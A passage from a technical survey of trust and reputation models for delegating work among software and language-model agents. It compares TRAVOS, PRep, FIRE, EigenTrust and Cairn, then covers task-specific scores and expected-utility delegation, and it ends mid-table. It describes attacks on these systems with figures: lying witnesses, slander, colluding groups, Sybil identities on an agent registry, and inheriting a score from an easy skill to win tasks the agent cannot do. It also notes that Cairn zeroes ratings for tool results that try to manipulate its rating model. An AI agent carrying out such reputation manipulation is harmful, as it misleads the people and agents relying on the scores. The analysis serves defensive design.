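P is a competitor of X, though the truster doesn't know it. Without the filter, the three reports give X a score of 0.32, and the truster would choose Y. But when P gave similarly low scores in the past, the suppliers then succeeded 11 times out of 15, so the filter removes almost all of P's 61 reported jobs. This raises the score from the reports to 0.74. Adding the truster's own three successes brings X's score to 0.35 without the filter and 0.82 with it.

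The filter discounts inaccurate witnesses whatever the reason for their errors, so it treats a liar the same as an honest witness that gets unusual service, which is right for A's purposes. But a witness that honestly reports 0.79 for agents that really succeed 81% of the time will end up with an accuracy close to 0, because the outcomes fall in the next bin. Wider bins make this less common but let larger distortions through. The filter also learns about a witness only when A hires an agent that the witness has reported on, so it learns slowly about witnesses whose advice A ignores.

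### Comparing witnesses with the majority

A truster with no history of its witnesses can still compare their reports. Whitby and colleagues extended the Beta Reputation System to drop reports that differ too much from the general opinion. The extended system calculates a pooled score from all the reports, and drops a witness if that score falls in an extreme tail of the distribution the witness reported. It then recalculates the score from the remaining reports and repeats the test until it drops no more witnesses.

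This test works without any record of past reports, but only if most of the evidence is honest. Teacy and colleagues note that when nobody has dealt with a trustee, the only agents that offer an opinion may be those with a reason to lie. The test can also fail when most witnesses are honest. In the web-content case, two of the three witnesses favour X, but P's 61 jobs dominate the pooled score of 0.32. That score is well within P's distribution, but at about the 1.6th percentile of Q's and the 1.1th of R's. A cut-off of 1% therefore drops nobody, and raising it to 2% drops the two honest witnesses and keeps the liar.

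Teacy and colleagues compared the two filters in a simulated market with 20 witnesses and 101 providers, whose success rates ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Accurate witnesses reported their true counts, noisy ones added random error, and liars inverted their scores, for example reporting 0.8 as 0.2. They tested five mixtures of witnesses, averaging over 50 independent episodes for each, and measured the mean error between the truster's scores and the real success rates. For comparison, a truster that gave every provider 0.5 would have a mean error of about 0.25.

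In the first comparison, the truster had no dealings with the providers and relied only on reports. When some or all of the witnesses were liars, TRAVOS did at least as well as the majority filter. TRAVOS's error fell as it gained experience of the witnesses, while the majority filter's error stayed the same because it doesn't learn from the past. Both did better than the constant guess of 0.5 when half the witnesses lied and worse when all of them did, though TRAVOS fell short by less. The majority filter did slightly better than TRAVOS when every witness was noisy and the truster had fewer than ten interactions with each, probably because the random errors averaged out.

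The researchers then also gave the truster some direct experience of the providers, and fixed its experience of each witness at ten interactions. When half the witnesses lied, using reports made the truster's estimates worse for a time than using direct trust alone, because ten interactions were not enough for it to learn to ignore the liars. The problem disappeared with twenty interactions.

That result is a problem for the rule of asking witnesses whenever direct evidence is thin, because an agent that has just joined a market knows little about either the trustees or the witnesses. The rule would work better if it also considered what A knows about the witnesses. The simulated liars were also consistent, which makes them easy to catch. A witness that lies only about its main rival would keep a high accuracy, and the filter would let the lie through.

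### Correcting a biased witness

P's low reports usually preceded success, so they contain information that TRAVOS discards. Haghpanah and desJardins (2012) try to recover it in *PRep*. Their truster deals with one trustee itself, asks the witness about the same trustee, and compares the two records to estimate how the witness distorts its reports. The model has fifteen types of witness: an honest one, seven optimists that report between 10% and 70% of failures as successes, and seven pessimists that do the reverse. The truster then corrects the witness's reports about other trustees for the most likely distortion.

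If an optimist turns a fraction $\omega$ of failures into successes and reports $\hat m$ successes in $N$ jobs, the true number is about

$$m=\frac{\hat m-\omega N}{1-\omega}$$

An optimist with $\omega=0.4$ that reports 14 successes in 20 jobs probably saw 10. If a truster had learned that P turns 60% of successes into failures, it would read P's report of 15 successes in 61 jobs as 37 or 38 successes.

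Haghpanah and desJardins tested PRep against TRAVOS in repeated games in which agents could cooperate or defect. The truster and each of ten witnesses played ten rounds with the trustee, and about 41% of the witnesses were unbiased. PRep's average error in estimating the trustee's reliability was 0.043, compared with 0.078 for TRAVOS, and its payoff per round was about 9% higher. By thirty direct interactions, the two models were equally accurate. PRep had an advantage because all the bias was of the kind it assumes, but the researchers also supplied TRAVOS with the trustee's level of honesty, which PRep had to estimate.

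PRep assumes that a witness distorts its reports in the same way for every trustee. The assumption fails when a competitor is honest about everyone except one rival, a case Haghpanah and desJardins leave to future work. PRep can also miss bias, since an optimistic witness has no failures to change into successes when it reports on an agent that always succeeds. In one experiment, PRep classed about 28 witnesses in 100 as honest when only about seven were. It is best suited to witnesses whose bias is consistent, such as agents that grade generously. If a witness invents its counts, discarding its report is safer than correcting it, because the corrected report is still weighted as if the invented jobs had taken place.

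### Weighing several kinds of evidence

REGRET and FIRE add sources of information that can help when both direct experience and reliable witnesses are scarce. Sabater and Sierra introduced REGRET in 2001. In REGRET, the truster rates the reliability of its own experience by how many outcomes it has recorded and how much they vary. It weights direct trust by that reliability and gives the remaining weight to reputation, so witnesses have less influence as the truster's own record grows.

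REGRET bases a trustee's reputation on witnesses' reports, the agents it associates with, and its role in the market. A truster that has heard nothing about a translator might still know that the translator works closely with a careless one, or that agents with its certification tend to do well. REGRET also uses social relations to judge the witnesses. A rule might give a witness low credibility if it competes with the trustee. Such a rule would have given the web-content truster reason to doubt P before P had any history. But the truster needs to know which agents cooperate and which compete, and agents in an open market can hide this.

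FIRE, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published in its full form in 2006, uses direct experience, rules about roles, witness reports and references. A trustee collects the references from its past clients and shows them to new ones. Each source $k$ supplies a score $T_k$ and a reliability $r_k$, and the designer sets a weight $w_k$ for each kind of source:

$$T=\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k T_k}{\sum_k w_k r_k}$$

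Suppose A sets weights of 2 for its own experience, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references. C scores 0.60 from A's experience (reliability 0.3), 0.80 from witnesses (reliability 0.6) and 0.95 from references (reliability 0.9), which gives a combined score of 0.77. If A gives C more work with similar results and the reliability of A's own experience rises to 0.9, the combined score falls to 0.70.

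References save A from having to search for witnesses, but C chooses which ones to show. A translator that fails half its jobs can still present ten glowing references, so A can learn little about its failures from their number or tone. Giving references a low weight limits how much they can mislead A, but it doesn't make them more informative.

These formulas require the designer to make more choices than pooling does. The beta model weighs evidence by counting jobs, while in FIRE the designer has to decide that a witness report deserves half the weight of direct experience. The right ratio depends on how many witnesses lie, which the designer may not know.

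### Spreading trust through a network

EigenTrust takes the further step of weighing each agent's opinion by what everyone else thinks of that agent. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Each agent $i$ subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with agent $j$ from its satisfactory ones and replaces any negative result with 0. It then divides by its total over all agents, so that its trust in the others, $c_{ij}$, adds up to 1. The global score of $j$ is

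$$t_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i$$

Each agent's score depends on the scores of the agents that trust it, so the system starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. Suppose A gives 0.8 of its trust to B and 0.2 to C, B divides its trust equally between A and C, and C trusts only A. The scores settle at 0.42 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.25 for C. An agent's score is the share of time a random walker would spend at that agent if it chose each move in proportion to the current agent's trust in the others. PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages, uses the same idea.

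Like Griffiths's scores, B's 0.33 can only be used to rank agents, because it is a share of the network's trust and not a probability of success. Because negative results are replaced with 0, A also contributes the same amount to the score of an agent that has failed A fifty times as to the score of one A has never met.

In EigenTrust's random walk, a group of agents that trust only one another would trap the walker and absorb all the trust that reached them. To prevent this, EigenTrust sends the walker back, with a fixed probability at each step, to an agent that the designers trust in advance. Every score therefore depends on which agents the designers choose. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) observe in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that this reliance on pre-trusted agents keeps EigenTrust from being fully distributed.

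### A shared reputation service for AI agents

Agents that run on language models can produce reports much more easily than earlier systems could. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a public service where agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it and rate it afterwards. In one integration, a small language model reads each tool call with part of the result and writes the rating automatically. The result may contain text meant to manipulate the model, so the scoring guide sets the rating for any such attempt at 0.

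A rating runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of up to 1, with 0.5 for an agent that only inspected the tool. Cairn adds the ratings to beta counts, which lose half their weight every three days. If $\mu$ is the beta score and $n$ is the remaining weight of the ratings, it reports

$$c=\frac{n}{n+3},\qquad \text{score}=c\,\mu+(1-c)\times 0.5$$

together with $c$ as a confidence value. One rating of 0 for an agent nobody has rated before lowers its score only to 0.458, so the inflated report that swamped the TRAVOS example would have little effect here. But the formula pulls scores towards 0.5 twice, once in the beta prior and again through $c$, and decay keeps $n$ small. An agent that does flawless work and gets one full-weight rating a day never rises above about 0.72. A truster that ranks agents by this score will favour the ones that get rated often.

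Chard and colleagues simulated dishonest agents over 100 random seeds, with a constant of 5 in place of 3. For agents that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate, the final scores differed from their true accuracy by 0.017 on average. Cairn flagged 95% of the agents that behaved well at first and then started giving wrong answers, and it flagged the rest when the simulation ran longer.

Slander, in which some agents rated every peer 0, was much more damaging. Cairn hardly ever classified honest agents as untrustworthy while the slanderers were a minority, but it misclassified nearly all of them as the slanderers approached half the population. Colluding groups that praised their own members and gave everyone else low ratings caused a similar collapse once they were the majority. Cairn gives every agent's ratings equal weight, regardless of how reliable its past ratings were, so it cannot recover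 once honest agents are outnumbered.

The way agents used the scores also affected how well Cairn could find liars. Its F1 score, which is 1 only if the system flags every liar and nobody else, was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to use any agent below a cut-off for score and confidence, because agents that got no work also got no ratings.

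In a field test, a language model rated about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and a second model mostly agreed with its ratings. The ratings had almost no correlation with the agents' popularity on the site. The median popularity score was 117 for poorly rated agents and 116 for well-rated ones. Comments are not delegated tasks, but the result is a reason not to use likes in place of witness reports.

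### One party posing as many witnesses

In Cairn's simulations, the breaking point comes when about half of the witnesses are dishonest. In an open system, one party can easily gain a majority by registering many agents and having them all act as witnesses, which is called a Sybil attack. Easy registration also lets an agent with a bad record re-register under a new name.

An attacker who registers many false witnesses can also get past the TRAVOS filter. Under its formulas, an unknown witness that claims a perfect record with C over a huge number of jobs adds only 1.1 successes and 0.4 failures to A's counts. But twenty such witnesses raise C's score from 0.60 to 0.71, and twenty that give B bad reports lower B's score from 0.83 to 0.43. The filter will discount these witnesses once A has compared their reports with outcomes, but by then the attacker can replace them with new ones.

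In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ratings from ERC-8004, a registry for AI agents on public blockchains. They covered three blockchains from the registry's launch in January 2026 to mid-May. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account. The researchers traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers that shared a funder.

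| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's average past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

A shared funder suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it, so the first row may be too high. The low cost of manipulating ratings is harder to dispute, because the registry accepts ratings of almost any size and one extreme rating can outweigh all the others in a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to 0. Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one more top rating to pass 90. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each chain came without evidence that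 the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent. The standard's specification warns against averaging unfiltered ratings and leaves users to choose reviewers they trust, but the services that would help them choose don't exist yet.

Better statistics alone can't solve the problem. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves their reputations unchanged, so that only the pattern of reports matters. Suppose a market has fifty translators. To get a top score, C's owner registers fifty new agents and has them file the same reports about one another as the real fifty did. The network now has two identical halves, and swapping their labels would leave the pattern of reports unchanged. A symmetric function must therefore give the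 real B and its fake copy, which C's owner controls, the same score.

The proof doesn't apply to scores that A calculates from its own position, because A is in only one of the halves. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such scores resist Sybil attacks. Some of the functions that meet these conditions treat trust as a flow. If A trusts D up to 10 units and D trusts C up to 3, then at most 3 units can flow from A through D to C. Any fake agent whose only link to the honest network is through C also gets at most 3, however highly C's other identities rate it.

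Starting from a trusted agent does not by itself stop attackers from inflating their scores. Stannat and colleagues note that in a version of PageRank whose walker returns to the truster, an attacker can gain by adding one fake identity and creating heavy links in both directions between itself and the fake. The walker then bounces between the two. If it returns to the truster with probability 0.1 at each step, it visits the attacker about five times before returning, instead of perhaps once.

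Stannat and colleagues also show that an attacker can profit from many fake identities even when a trust measure is resistant in Cheng and Friedman's sense. That standard requires that no fake identity score higher than the attacker or overtake an agent that was ahead of it. Maximum flow meets this standard, but a thousand fake agents behind C can each score 3. If honest agents then do some work for each of them, the attacker gains a thousand times over. *AgentValve* (2026), a design for payments between AI agents, prevents this by limiting the total amount that honest agents extend to a region of the network, so creating more identities there doesn't increase it. But honest newcomers get nothing until an established agent is willing to take a risk on them.

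## Trust that depends on the kind of task

So far A has kept one score for each translator, covering both contracts and patents. Suppose A now sorts the jobs in its log by type.

| | Contracts | Patents | All jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| C | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

B has the better overall record, but C looks like the better choice for patents. With task-specific trust, A keeps a separate trust score for each kind of task, or skill, so it can send contracts to B and patents to C. A single score would hide this difference even if A had a longer log, because it averages results across all tasks.

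Separate scores each rest on much less evidence. A's uncertainty about B was 0.17 across all ten jobs, but it is 0.5 for patents alone. With 20 translators and 15 kinds of document, A would need 300 records, and even 900 jobs would give each record only three outcomes on average. *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic* (2013) notes that a truster with a separate rating for each context has trouble with new contexts. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes the same dilemma for language-model agents. A truster that relies only on evidence from the same task will often be unable to delegate, while one that transfers trust between tasks too readily will get worse results.

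*CADMAS-CTX* keeps a separate beta record for each agent, skill and set of circumstances, and reports that using too many categories can lose most of the benefit of separate records. In one experiment, a team of three agents built on GPT-4o, an older model, answered questions from GAIA, which require tools such as web search. The team got 44.2% right when its records separated three levels of difficulty, 39.5% with twelve categories, and 38.1% with one record per skill.

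A truster can use narrow task categories if it borrows evidence from related ones. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* (2017), which deals with devices that request services from one another, breaks each task into characteristics. A device that has handled location data in one task and images in another already has a record relevant to traffic monitoring, which needs both. This method requires someone to list the characteristics of every task. The alternative is to infer from past results which skills go together.

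### Pooling evidence across skills

Xia and Wang take this second approach in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* Their score for an agent on skill $k$ is a weighted average of its results on all skills:

$$T_k=\frac{\sum_j w_{kj}\,n_j\,o_j}{\sum_j w_{kj}\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of outcomes the truster has recorded for the agent on skill $j$, and $o_j$ is their average. The weight $w_{kj}$, an entry in what Xia and Wang call the coupling matrix, determines how much an outcome on skill $j$ counts towards the score for skill $k$. An outcome on skill $k$ itself always has a weight of 1.

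If every other weight is 0, each skill has its own separate score. If every weight is 1, the formula gives one overall average, the same for all skills. Between these extremes, the truster can give related skills a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta=0.1$, ten contracts count as much as one patent when A scores B for patents, so B's score is

$$\frac{2\times0.5+0.1\times8\times1}{2+0.1\times8}=\frac{1.8}{2.8}=0.64$$

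| Weight of a contract in the patent score | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pooling) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 1 (full pooling) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

B overtakes C once the weight passes about 0.44. The right weight depends on how well contract work predicts patent work, and A can't estimate that from thirteen jobs with two translators.

A truster with records on many agents can estimate the weight. Xia and Wang's adaptive version calculates the correlation between two skills across all the agents and sets the weight to $\beta$ times that correlation, or to 0 if the correlation is negative. If translators who do well on contracts also tend to do well on patents, A gives results on one more weight when judging the other. The estimate needs a fair number of agents. With only B and C, the correlation between contracts and patents is exactly −1 because B did better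 on one and C on the other.

### When borrowing reduces regret

Xia and Wang first tested the formula in a simulation with 12 agents and four skills, divided into two groups of related skills. They varied how much the agents differed, how many outcomes the truster had, and how closely the skills in a group were correlated, and ran 500 trials for each setting. They judged each method by its regret, averaged over the four skills.

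Partial pooling helped most when the agents differed greatly and evidence was scarce. When each agent had one outcome per skill and agents typically differed by about 0.6 on each skill, average regret was 0.107 with partial pooling and 0.176 with separate scores. The two methods converged with more outcomes, because each skill's own record became reliable enough to use alone.

Regret fell from 0.160 to 0.109 as the weight $\beta$ rose to 0.1, and larger weights brought almost no further improvement. This is probably because borrowed evidence was breaking ties. When each agent has a single pass or fail on a skill, several of the twelve will usually share the top score of 1. Any weight between 0 and 1 then ranks an agent that also passed on the related skill above one that failed on it, and the exact value doesn't affect the order.

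When skills were uncorrelated, borrowing between them with a fixed weight increased regret by 0.018. The adaptive version avoided this by borrowing almost nothing, which makes it the safer choice as long as all the agents are honest.

### When one score is good enough

If each agent's ability varies little from one skill to another, a single score per agent works as well as separate scores for each skill and rests on more evidence. A single score can also work well when the best agent changes with the task, provided that choosing the wrong agent reduces success only slightly. *CADMAS-CTX* reports a test of two older models on 200 programming problems. GPT-4o solved 91.2% of the 112 short problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.5%, but on the 88 longer ones Claude solved 56.5% and GPT-4o 38.0%. A truster with one score per model would see about 75% for Claude and 68% for GPT-4o, and would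 send everything to Claude. Switching to GPT-4o for the short problems would raise overall success by only about one percentage point, although *CADMAS-CTX* presents the change in ranking as a reason to keep separate records.

Language models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. When skills are this closely linked, an overall score is a good guide to most of them.

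The link may be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. For models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived, it explained 64%. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence at best. Even the larger sample is of little use to a truster, who usually chooses among the best few candidates. Much of the shared factor comes from differences between weak and strong models, and most of those differences disappear when only the best candidates are compared.

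### Records from real agents

Xia and Wang analysed published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, to see whether real agents specialise enough for task-specific trust to help. The 14 agents combined four older language models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 70B, with four programs for planning and carrying out the work. All had attempted the same 168 tasks. Xia and Wang treated the main app in each task as the skill it required, which gave seven skills, such as phone, payments and music. They compared three ways to assign the tasks.

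| Who gets each task | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The best single agent | 0.488 | 82 |
| The best agent for each skill | 0.542 | 91 |
| The best agent for each task | 0.798 | 134 |

Xia and Wang found that different agents did best on phone, payment and music tasks, and that assigning tasks by skill led to nine more completed tasks than using the best single agent. But they picked the best agents and scored them on the same 168 tasks, so some of that gain is probably luck. With 14 agents and only about 24 tasks per skill, at least one agent will usually score well by chance. If all 14 had been equally good, each succeeding at random half the time, the same comparison would still have shown a gain of about 0.1 in success rate, twice what Xia and Wang found. Luck matters less with real agents, because some are clearly better than others and they tend to fail on the same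 hard tasks. The result still needs to be checked on tasks that were not used to pick the winners.

Xia and Wang repeated the comparison on subsets of the tasks and on a separate, harder set. In these results an agent could get partial credit for a task.

| Tasks | Average outcomes per agent and skill | Correlation between skills | Gain from choosing by skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 168 | 24.0 | 0.79 | 0.041 |
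| Difficulty 1 | 11.4 | 0.56 | 0.063 |
| Difficulty 2 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.089 |
| Difficulty 3 | 9.0 | 0.68 | 0.059 |
| Harder set, 380 tasks | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.010 |

They conclude that choosing by skill gives a larger gain when the skills are less correlated. The number of outcomes explains the gains in the table about as well. The three subsets with the fewest outcomes have the largest gains, and the set with the most outcomes has the smallest, as would be expected from chance. Small samples also make correlations look weaker than they are. The table therefore can't separate real specialisation from chance.

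The same problem affects Xia and Wang's suggested test of whether a truster's log justifies task-specific scores. The log passes if choosing the best agent for each task would beat the best single agent by at least 0.05, choosing by skill would beat it by at least 0.03, and at least two agents are each the best at some skill. The 168 tasks pass, but the harder set fails. The test needs no new runs, but it would be more convincing if the truster picked the best agents using one half of the log and scored them on the other.

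No truster could reach 0.798, because that figure comes from choosing the agent after seeing which ones succeeded. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, measured how much of this kind of gain a program can get when it must choose a model from the question alone. They used eight small language models and four benchmarks. A perfect choice for every question would have beaten the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points, but the best program they tested got 7.5% to 14.4% of that gain.

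Choosing by skill achieved about a sixth of the possible gain on AppWorld, but a much larger share in a study of newer models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 294 questions to 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The questions covered seven types of task, including mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents. The best single model answered 245 correctly, and at least one other model correctly answered 29 of the questions it missed. Assigning one model to each type of task recovered 21 of those 29. However, Lee used the same questions to pick the models and to score them, and 5.4% of the individual results changed on a second run. The difference from AppWorld still makes sense, because writing code to operate a phone app is much like writing code to operate a music app, whereas coding and data extraction call for different abilities.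 Task-specific scores are more useful when the categories match real differences between agents.

A fixed table of assignments can save money. In Lee's study, one such table got 262 answers right for $3.33, while the best single model got 245 right for $7.69.

On AppWorld, newer models have left little to gain from choosing agents by skill. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completes 92.3% of the same 168 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completes 90.5%. Both complete more tasks than a perfect choice among the 14 older agents would have. If GPT-5.5 joined the pool, the other agents could add at most the 13 tasks it fails.

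### Scores inherited from another skill

Suppose a new translator, E, has done one contract for A, successfully, and no patents. With $\beta=0.1$, E's score for patents is

$$\frac{0.1\times1\times1}{0.1\times1}=1$$

E now ranks above C, which has translated two patents without a mistake and scores 0.95. The low weight was supposed to keep borrowed evidence from counting for much, but E has no patent record for the contract to be weighed against. In general, an agent with $n$ outcomes on a related skill, an average result of $o$ and no record on the skill in question gets

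$$\frac{\beta\,n\,o}{\beta\,n}=o$$

Both $\beta$ and $n$ cancel, so one successful contract counts for as much as a thousand. E got this score honestly, but a dishonest agent can get it on purpose by building a record on an easy skill and using that record to win work it cannot do.

Xia and Wang tried this on the AppWorld records with an attacker that had a perfect record on the note-taking app and no ability on the phone app. Across the honest agents, results on the two apps had a correlation of 0.86, so it was reasonable to use results on one app to judge an agent on the other. The attacker won the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94 out of a possible 1. One note-taking job was enough for the attack to work. It also worked from a newly registered identity, and when the attacker split its record among up to six identities.

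The attack can also distort the test on the log. For these two apps, the gain from choosing by skill was 0.19 with only honest agents. If the truster includes the attacker, the attacker's perfect average makes it look like the best single agent, and the gain appears to be −0.06. The truster would then conclude that separate scores were making its choices worse.

Several obvious defences fail. Limiting the number of note-taking jobs or lowering $\beta$ has no effect, because both cancel out. The adaptive version still borrows, because the two skills are correlated. In Xia and Wang's tests, capping the borrowed amount didn't help. A detector in those tests flagged every attacker, but it helped only if the truster acted on its warnings.

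Regret went back to 0 under a rule that an agent may not borrow from other skills until it has at least one outcome on the skill in question. An attacker can meet this requirement by failing a phone task, but it must then make up for that failure. Xia and Wang's attacker needed 64 successful note-taking jobs to win the phone tasks again after one failure, and 64 were not enough after two or more. This is because the formula, with $\beta=0.1$, gives a score of 6.4/7.4, or 0.86, for 64 borrowed successes and one direct failure, but only 0.76 after a second failure.

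Xia and Wang did not consider that an attacker's first phone task might succeed by chance, in which case all its evidence is favourable and its score is 1 again. An agent that succeeds at one phone task in three has a one-in-three chance of this each time it registers under a new name. The rule also gives no score to an agent with no direct outcomes, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

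A prior would deal with both problems. Xia and Wang do not test one, so the figures that follow are a separate calculation and not a result of theirs. Adding the uniform prior from the beta model, one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, changes the score to

$$\frac{1+\sum_j w_{kj}\,n_j\,o_j}{2+\sum_j w_{kj}\,n_j}$$

| Record, with $\beta=0.1$ | Without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
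| 1 borrowed success | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 24 borrowed successes | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| C's record: 2 direct successes, 1 borrowed failure | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 23 direct successes, 1 direct failure | 0.96 | 0.92 |

One contract now raises E's patent score only from 0.50 to 0.52. E would need 18 successful contracts to overtake C, and more than 110 to overtake the agent in the last row. The prior therefore protects honest agents with long records much better than those with short ones. An attacker can still win if jobs on the easy skill are cheap enough, but it has to pay for each one. A limit on such jobs would also now have an effect.

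Honest agents can also get misleading scores, because borrowed evidence keeps growing as long as an agent works on the related skill. If B went on to complete 200 contracts successfully, its patent score with $\beta=0.1$ would be 0.95 without the prior and 0.92 with it, even though B has failed one of its two patents.

*CADMAS-CTX* prevents this with a cap. When an agent has no outcomes in a category, the truster borrows from a neighbouring one, but the borrowed evidence counts for no more than about two outcomes. If the agent's true success rates in the two categories differ by $\Delta$ and the truster borrows the equivalent of $m$ outcomes, then after $n$ direct outcomes the borrowing distorts the score by at most

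$$\frac{m}{m+n}\,\Delta$$

With $m=2$ and a true difference of 0.4, the distortion is at most 0.2 after two direct outcomes and 0.07 after ten. A cap had no effect in Xia and Wang's tests because capped amounts cancel just as uncapped ones do. With the uniform prior, a cap of two outcomes would keep E's patent score at or below 3/4 however many contracts it completed. An honest agent with a thousand good contracts would have the same limit until it translated its first patent.

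## Choosing an agent from its scores

B and C charge different prices, and a trust score doesn't include price. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) points out that trust models don't specify what a truster should do with the result. It recommends taking the action with the highest expected utility, which is the standard rule in decision theory. The expected utility of delegating a task is the probability of success times the value of the task, minus the cost.

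Suppose a good translation is worth 100 to A, B charges 40 and C charges 25. Before C's failure, when their beta scores were 0.83 and 0.75, the expected values were

$$B:\;0.833\times100-40=43.3\qquad\qquad C:\;0.75\times100-25=50$$

A was right to choose C, although it had more reason to trust B. B's higher score was worth an extra 8.3, but B cost 15 more. C's failure then lowered its score to 0.60 and its expected value to 35, so at the same prices the next document should go to B.

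### When a failure does damage

A bad translation can be worse than none, for instance if A's owner signs a contract with a mistranslated clause. *Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* gives a rule that allows for this. If $p$ is the trust score, $G$ the gain from success, $D$ the damage from failure and $c$ the cost, which the truster pays either way, the truster picks the candidate with the highest

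$$pG-(1-p)D-c$$

The truster can also be a candidate. Suppose A could translate the document itself with a 95% chance of success, but would have to put off other work worth 70. The table uses the scores from before C's failure.

| Damage from a failure | C | B | A does it itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **50** | 43.3 | 25 |
| 100 | 25 | **26.7** | 20 |
| 200 | 0 | 10 | **15** |

C is the best choice for damage up to 80, and B is best from 80 to about 157. Above that, A should keep the document.

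*Clarifying Trust in Social Internet of Things* also reports a simulation in which each trustee had a random success rate, gain, damage and cost, all between 0 and 1. Trusters that used the full rule earned more than those that used success rate alone, which lost money in two of the three networks. But the random values make that loss almost inevitable. If gain, damage and cost all average 0.5, an agent with success rate $S$ brings an average profit of $0.5S-0.5(1-S)-0.5$, or $S-1$, which is never above 0. The simulation shows that ignoring cost can reduce profit, but it doesn't show how much profit would be lost in a market where better agents charge more.

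The rule uses the trust score and ignores confidence. For a single document, C after two successes has the same expected value as an agent with 74 successes and 24 failures. Confidence matters more if A commits a hundred documents to one agent in advance. Both agents have 25 expected failures, but the standard deviation is about 20 for C and 6 for the agent with the longer record. Confidence also matters if A might hire an agent partly to learn how good it is.

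### How much trust is enough

Setting the expected value to zero gives the lowest score at which delegating is better than leaving the task undone:

$$p>\frac{c+D}{G+D}$$

At C's price, the threshold is 0.25 when a failure does no damage and 0.75 when it does damage of 200. At B's price, the thresholds are 0.40 and 0.80. A single cut-off for all jobs would therefore lead to mistakes in both directions. If A always required a score of 0.8, it would refuse to give C letters that C could do at a profit and that do no damage if they fail. It would also give B documents that could do damage of 300, on which A would lose 6.7 on average.

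In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman reached an equivalent rule by treating trust as a bet. A person should trust if the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing is greater than the possible loss divided by the possible gain. When a failure causes 200 in damage, A stands to gain 75 from C or lose 225, so the threshold is odds of 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75.

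One of Coleman's examples is a London merchant banker who committed £200,000 to a Norwegian shipowner within minutes of a telephone call. The banker knew exactly how much the bank could lose but had only a rough idea of the future business it might gain. The probability of repayment was the main unknown, as Coleman thinks it often is. He says trusters look for information to move their estimate of this probability well away from the threshold. An extra report on C is therefore more useful when A's score for C is close to the threshold. When the threshold is 0.25, a single further failure would leave C well above it, so the report could affect only whether A prefers B to C.

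In Marsh's model, the truster cooperates if its situational trust (utility × importance × general trust, or $U\times I\times\hat T$) exceeds a threshold. In *And so, to Calculations*, a chapter of Marsh's textbook, the threshold is

$$\frac{\text{perceived risk}}{\text{perceived competence}}\times I$$

Importance, $I$, multiplies both sides of this formula and cancels out, so the truster is no more careful with an important task, even though the formula seems to make it so. It cooperates whenever $U\times\hat T\times\text{competence}$ is greater than the perceived risk. A would make the same decision about a trivial letter and a vital contract unless the contract's importance also raised A's estimate of the risk. The expected-value rule avoids this problem because it counts the damage from a failure separately.

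### Weighing several qualities at once

The expected-value rule requires A to assign a value to everything it cares about, including lateness and clumsy prose. Griffiths avoids this by keeping four trust scores for each agent. They estimate how likely the agent is to complete the task, charge no more than expected, finish on time, and deliver the expected quality. The truster combines these scores with the agent's advertised cost and quality.

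First it rounds each trust score into one of $s$ equal bands, called strata, by multiplying the score by $s$ and rounding up. With ten strata, a score of 0.35 becomes 4. Because a lower cost is better, the truster replaces each advertised cost with the highest cost among the candidates, plus 1, minus the agent's own cost. It then raises each factor $f_i$ to the power of a weight $\mu_i$ and multiplies the results:

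$$PV=\prod_i f_i^{\mu_i},\qquad \sum_i\mu_i=1$$

Griffiths gives an example of choosing between two agents, α and β, with ten strata. In the table, an arrow points from the original figure to the factor in the formula.

| | α | β | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
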